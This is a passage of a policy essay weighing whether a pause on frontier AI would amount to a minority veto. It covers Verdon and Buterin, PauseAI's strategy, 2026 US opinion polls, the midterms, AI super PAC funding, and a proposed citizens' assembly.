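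The answer is coherent, but Verdon does not stick to it. He also imagines an Earth where the halt lasts so long that civilisation cannot deflect an asteroid. And he believes in "hyperstition", the idea that beliefs about the future help to bring it about, so that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. Both ideas conflict with his claim that the future will arrive whatever anyone does. His case would be stronger if he claimed that a halt must end eventually but can last long enough to do harm. Then it could also last long enough to do some good, which is all that supporters of a temporary pause need.

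### Whose choice counts

Some of Verdon's remarks suggest that he doesn't want voters to decide, although his warning that democracy would become an illusion sounds as if he does. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported that Verdon had defended billionaires on the Lex Fridman Podcast that December, saying "it's kind of proof-of-stake voting". He thought the best of them had proved they could use capital well, whereas politicians win elections because they "speak the best on TV". The comparison was loose, and his examples were Musk's and Bezos's plans for space, not a pause on AI.

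Proof of stake is a way for a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, to settle which transactions are valid. Participants lock up some of their coins as a deposit, and their votes count in proportion to the coins they deposit. Anyone who cheats can lose part of the deposit. Suppose one person deposits 60 coins and 99 others deposit 40 between them. If all 99 vote against the large holder, they lose by 60 to 40.

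Some systems require more than a simple majority. Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, needs two thirds of the staked coins to make a decision final. There the large holder could not force a decision through alone but could hold up everyone else's, which would literally be a minority veto.

Votes are counted this way because people with large deposits lose the most if the system fails, which gives them reason to vote carefully. But people's stake in AI does not grow with their wealth. In a catastrophe the other 99 would lose their lives just as the richest person would, and a cure for cancer would be worth as much to them.

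In 2026 Verdon still called democracies "highly imperfect". Badly run companies die out, he told Manifold, but badly run governments are much harder to remove, so governments tend to be the slowest and arguably the worst at making policy. He seems to value democracy more as a protection against tyranny than as a way of deciding how fast technology should advance. He also gives the public's wishes no special weight in his ethics, because he measures progress by how much energy a civilisation captures and uses, not by human happiness.

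Verdon nevertheless said he wanted to steer policy in the United States and the world and to "affect public opinion". He described his posts, up to 100 a day, as part of a "memetic war" for people's minds. He said he was fighting it because policy follows opinion, and that his side had won "at least for now". A small, unelected group can legitimately try to persuade the public and the government. Pause campaigners do the same, so Verdon's case against them has to rest on what a pause would do rather than on who is asking for it.

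### Buterin and d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power but draws different conclusions. In a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, released on 25 March 2026, the two debated whether anyone can steer acceleration and whether slowing AI is realistic or desirable. Both favour open-source AI and wide access to it as protection against rule by a few.

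Buterin's alternative to e/acc is d/acc, short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, which grew out of his response to Andreessen's manifesto. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared Andreessen's hope that technology would make the future far better than the present, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit will not automatically find the right direction. He would therefore speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines and secure software. Verdon prefers to let the market explore every direction at once and to counter harmful uses of AI with better AI.

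They also disagree about how speed affects power. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the ratio between a leader and its rivals stays the same if every AI grows exponentially. A lab that is twice as capable as its rival remains twice as capable if both double every year. But if the stronger lab triples each year while the weaker one doubles, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 after one year and to 4.5 after two. In that case, acceleration could produce Verdon's singleton without a world government.

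Buterin accepts that the world may need to slow down. In January 2025 he suggested that, as a last resort, industrial-scale AI hardware should run only if several international bodies approve it every week. The approval would cover all such machines or none, so nobody could use it to favour one country or company.

Buterin does not trust every plan for a halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he objects to "Plan C", in which safety-minded labs would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He argues that the race for that lead could leave a few institutions making the decisions about advanced AI and deepen the mistrust between them. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he would rather rely on open models, widely distributed defences and international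 oversight. Verdon would probably agree with him about Plan C, but would see international oversight as a step towards the world government he fears.

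## The pause advocates' answer and what the public wants

Pause campaigners answer that they cannot block anything themselves and can only try to persuade governments, which have that power. They also say that the AI companies are the ones overriding everybody else, by exposing the public to a danger without asking.

### Persuading and blocking

Pause campaigners have to convince people in power, many of whom voters can remove, whereas someone with a veto can stop a decision without convincing anyone. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI describes itself as a community of volunteers who "aim to convince our governments to step in", and says most of them consider themselves techno-optimists. They protest, email politicians and try to win over the public. They could only keep arguing when Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

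PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a pause, and this answer covers only the first. In that one, a few governments start negotiating a treaty and others join, as they did to ban blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The second relies on chip suppliers. Virtually all the chips that labs use for training depend on Nvidia, ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so PauseAI reasons that if any of the three paused, the whole industry would have to. It therefore proposes to lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them.

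If ASML's management gave in, a few people would halt frontier AI worldwide without a vote in any parliament, which would be a minority veto. Accelerationists would find it awkward to object, since a free market lets a company refuse a sale, and Sacks told the labs that they need no one's permission to stop. But campaigners cannot defend this route by saying that only governments can impose a halt.

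### People the labs never asked

PauseAI compares AI development to a test flight on a new plane that its engineers give a 14% chance of crashing. Few people would get on, but PauseAI says "we're all boarding the AI plane". The 14% is the average probability that AI researchers gave for a very bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median answer was 5%, so the typical researcher is less worried than the comparison suggests, although few people would board at 5% either.

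People can avoid the risks of travel by staying at home, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot cannot opt out of an AI catastrophe, and he probably owns no shares in the company that might cause it. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence makes this complaint, writing that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains. Factory smoke creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

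Accelerationists can reply that a global halt would also bind people who never voted for it. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea together could probably cut off most of the supply of advanced chips, but they have about 7% of the world's population. Everyone else would have elected none of the governments that imposed the halt. A treaty would be fairer, because each country could decide whether to join, but it might not hold. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht shares Hsu's worry about a single country that stays out, and he doubts that America could persuade or threaten every such country into joining.

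Both sides have a point about consent, but their complaints are not equally strong. Most people think that endangering someone needs more justification than failing to help them. A chemical company needs permission to release poison near a village, but not to abandon its research on a medicine. A pause, however, also stops other people from doing research. A better distinction is whether anyone can reverse the mistake. Governments can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo an extinction. Even so, lifting a pause won't bring back patients who died waiting for a treatment.

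### A ban until the public agrees

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, proposes a ban that would be lifted only once there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people had signed it by July 2026, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

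Under this wording, the public has to approve ending the ban but not starting it. The institute does not define "strong" or say which country's public counts. If "strong" means two thirds of voters, 34% could keep the ban in force against the other 66%. A minority of scientists could also keep it in force by denying that a consensus exists. Constitutions protect some rights similarly, by requiring a large majority to remove them. But an American ban would probably be an ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal without meeting either condition.

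The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That description fits the condition about science well, but not the condition about the public, who could reject a system that every scientist considered safe.

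### Do Americans think AI is moving too fast?

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table paraphrases the questions and gives the party figures in the order Democrats, Republicans, independents.

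| Pollster | Question | Sample and dates | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 1,005 registered voters, 23–26 January | 59% too quickly | 64%, 54%, 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | 55% stop or slow down | 68%, 41%, 58% |
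| Quinnipiac University | Should US companies stop or slow down work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | 77% stop or slow down | Not published |
| AP-NORC | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | 64% too fast | 76%, 54%, no separate figure |
| The Economist/YouGov | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 1,381 registered voters, 2–5 October | 71% too quickly | 82%, 59%, 74% |

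Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with party figures, but most Republicans were also worried in three of them. In the fourth, by CBS, only 41% were. Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development, months before the incidents that alarmed Amodei.

Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, commissioned a sixth poll for his new organisation, so he had an interest in the result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of the 1,502 registered voters polled in September thought AI was moving too fast. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. This is weak evidence, because few people of any party would side with the billionaires. AI also came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, a result Bores had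 less to gain from. In a different survey, covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but was gaining importance faster than any other. Opinions on a subject that people rank so low can change quickly.

### Slow down, stop or ban

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want stricter testing. Of the five polls, only Quinnipiac's and CBS's offered a halt as an answer, and most people in both chose something milder. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the CBS poll, 12% wanted a stop, 43% a slowdown, 37% the current pace and 7% more speed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

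The 18-point gap between the two polls, taken about a week apart, is unlikely to be chance and probably comes mostly from the wording. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a stop that would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS offered a stop with no end. The temporary version is closer to what pause campaigners want and evidently more popular, but 70% still did not choose it. Independent safety standards were far more popular. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% would require companies to meet them even if this slowed AI down, and 9% would not. In the same poll, 74% had not much trust in the people running the companies, or none at all.

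Larger majorities support a ban when pollsters ask about superintelligence. The pollster Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025) between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the other 95% include people who were undecided or wanted only some regulation. His colleague Anthony Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and said the institute had, although its poll covered only Americans.

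A year later, over half of American voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) covers a poll on a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, so a voter who wanted only the ban might still have backed it. Superintelligence also does not exist yet, so banning it would take away nothing voters already have. The evidence suggests that most voters oppose superintelligence and want slower progress, but that fewer would stop frontier development now.

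### Use and consent

Accelerationists can point to what people do rather than what they tell pollsters. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and by Andreessen's reasoning each of them is a willing customer. This is good evidence that people value the AI they have. It would count heavily against a campaign to switch off ChatGPT, but a pause would leave existing systems running.

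A person who uses one model has not agreed to the development of a much more powerful one. Her use may help pay for it, but she could not prevent it by quitting. If all 1.2 billion users contributed equally to OpenAI's income, her leaving would reduce that income by less than a billionth. She would lose a useful product and face the same danger. People in this position can get what they want only by acting together, which is one reason to settle such questions by voting.

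Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it, almost the same share as among Americans in general. Among all Americans, 59% supported strict regulation and 25% supported minimal regulation. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week, and that 81% consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

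### Elected officials on both sides

Trump won a national election and rejects a slowdown, so campaigners cannot claim that the country's elected leadership supports them. But people vote for a president for many reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he handles AI. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

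Several state legislatures have passed laws regulating AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Elected legislators passed all three laws, so the complaint about an unelected minority doesn't apply to them. But none of the laws stops a company from training a model, so they aren't a mandate for a pause either.

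Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose elected officials.

### The midterms

Krueger reads the midterm elections of November 2026 as a demand for a pause. Voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted a similar call and won re-election. Krueger argues that voters were objecting to AI itself as well as to higher power bills and data centres near their homes. He also cites polling in which most Americans want US companies to pause on their own until Congress acts.

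Krueger is an advocate, and the results have other explanations. Voters who feared higher electricity bills would have voted the same way as those who feared extinction. The measures were not about frontier AI, and their success is better evidence of hostility to the industry than of support for an international moratorium.

Leicht had expected this mixture of motives to cause trouble. In the spring, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres, he wrote that the idea appealed to the populist wings of both parties but would repel the moderates whose votes it needed in the Senate. Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, had rejected the proposal within hours. Leicht also predicted that groups worried about jobs or the environment would settle for a domestic moratorium and put off the treaty, and that frontier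 development would then move abroad, where American voters could not influence it.

The elections weakened his forecast that the idea would stay on the fringe, since candidates for governor who supported it won in two very different states. Krueger quotes a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of her party's agenda. But Congress has not passed a pause, and a win for a data-centre moratorium does not address Leicht's worry about the treaty.

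### Who pays for the accelerationist campaign

Accelerationists have their own political campaign, and very few people fund it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future (2026) reported receipts of $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission for 2025, and it reported another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026.

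Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the committee $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. The four supplied about 99% of what the committee had raised by the end of March. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the wider network claimed more than $140 million in April. The network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to disclose its donors, as Citation Needed points out.

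Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was one of the network's main targets. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

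The money achieved little in November. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated just before the vote that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races supported losing candidates. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

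Supporters of regulation also rely on a few wealthy people. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards but is not a pause campaign, spent about $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that employees of Anthropic gave more than 90% of the $3.4 million it received from April to June, including $1 million from Amodei.

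Leading the Future, like PauseAI, is trying to persuade people, and voters were free to ignore it. But Andreessen can hardly object to a small, unelected group seeking influence over AI policy when he and three others paid for nearly all of Leading the Future. The national rules the committee wants would override laws that elected state legislators passed, although Congress would have its own mandate to do that.

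### A citizens' assembly

Some evidence for the accelerationists' charge of elitism comes from inside the safety movement. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, has reported that some people around her fear involving the public. The charge fits people who want limits on everyone but do not trust the public to discuss them. It does not fit PauseAI, which spends much of its effort getting the public involved.

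In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose involving the public directly through a citizens' assembly. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. The members question experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland held an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly recommended legalisation, and about two thirds of voters then supported it.

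Landemore and Tang think the labs and the governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes for the hare only if he expects someone else to leave. Suppose a lab with four rivals values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 3, and slowing down while any rival races at 0. It should slow down if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will slow down is above 30%. If it thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is about 66% (0.9<sup>4</sup>), so it slows down. At 70% each, the chance falls to about 24%, so it races.

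A little more trust can therefore change the outcome without a world government. To build that trust, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators could provide the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust people the labs invited in, so the assembly would be the witness. The plan fails if racing is worth more than a shared slowdown. If the lab valued racing at 12, it would race however much it trusted the others. Verdon expects America and China to break any deal for this reason.

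Accelerationists could also object that the assembly's members would be unelected and could not be voted out. The assembly would be independent of all national governments, including elected ones, and whoever chose the experts could influence the result. Pause campaigners might worry that the assembly would take too long or that governments would ignore it. They would also risk its members hearing all the evidence and voting to continue AI development. An assembly could give the Statement on Superintelligence the measure of public buy-in it lacks, but only if campaigners were willing to accept such a vote.
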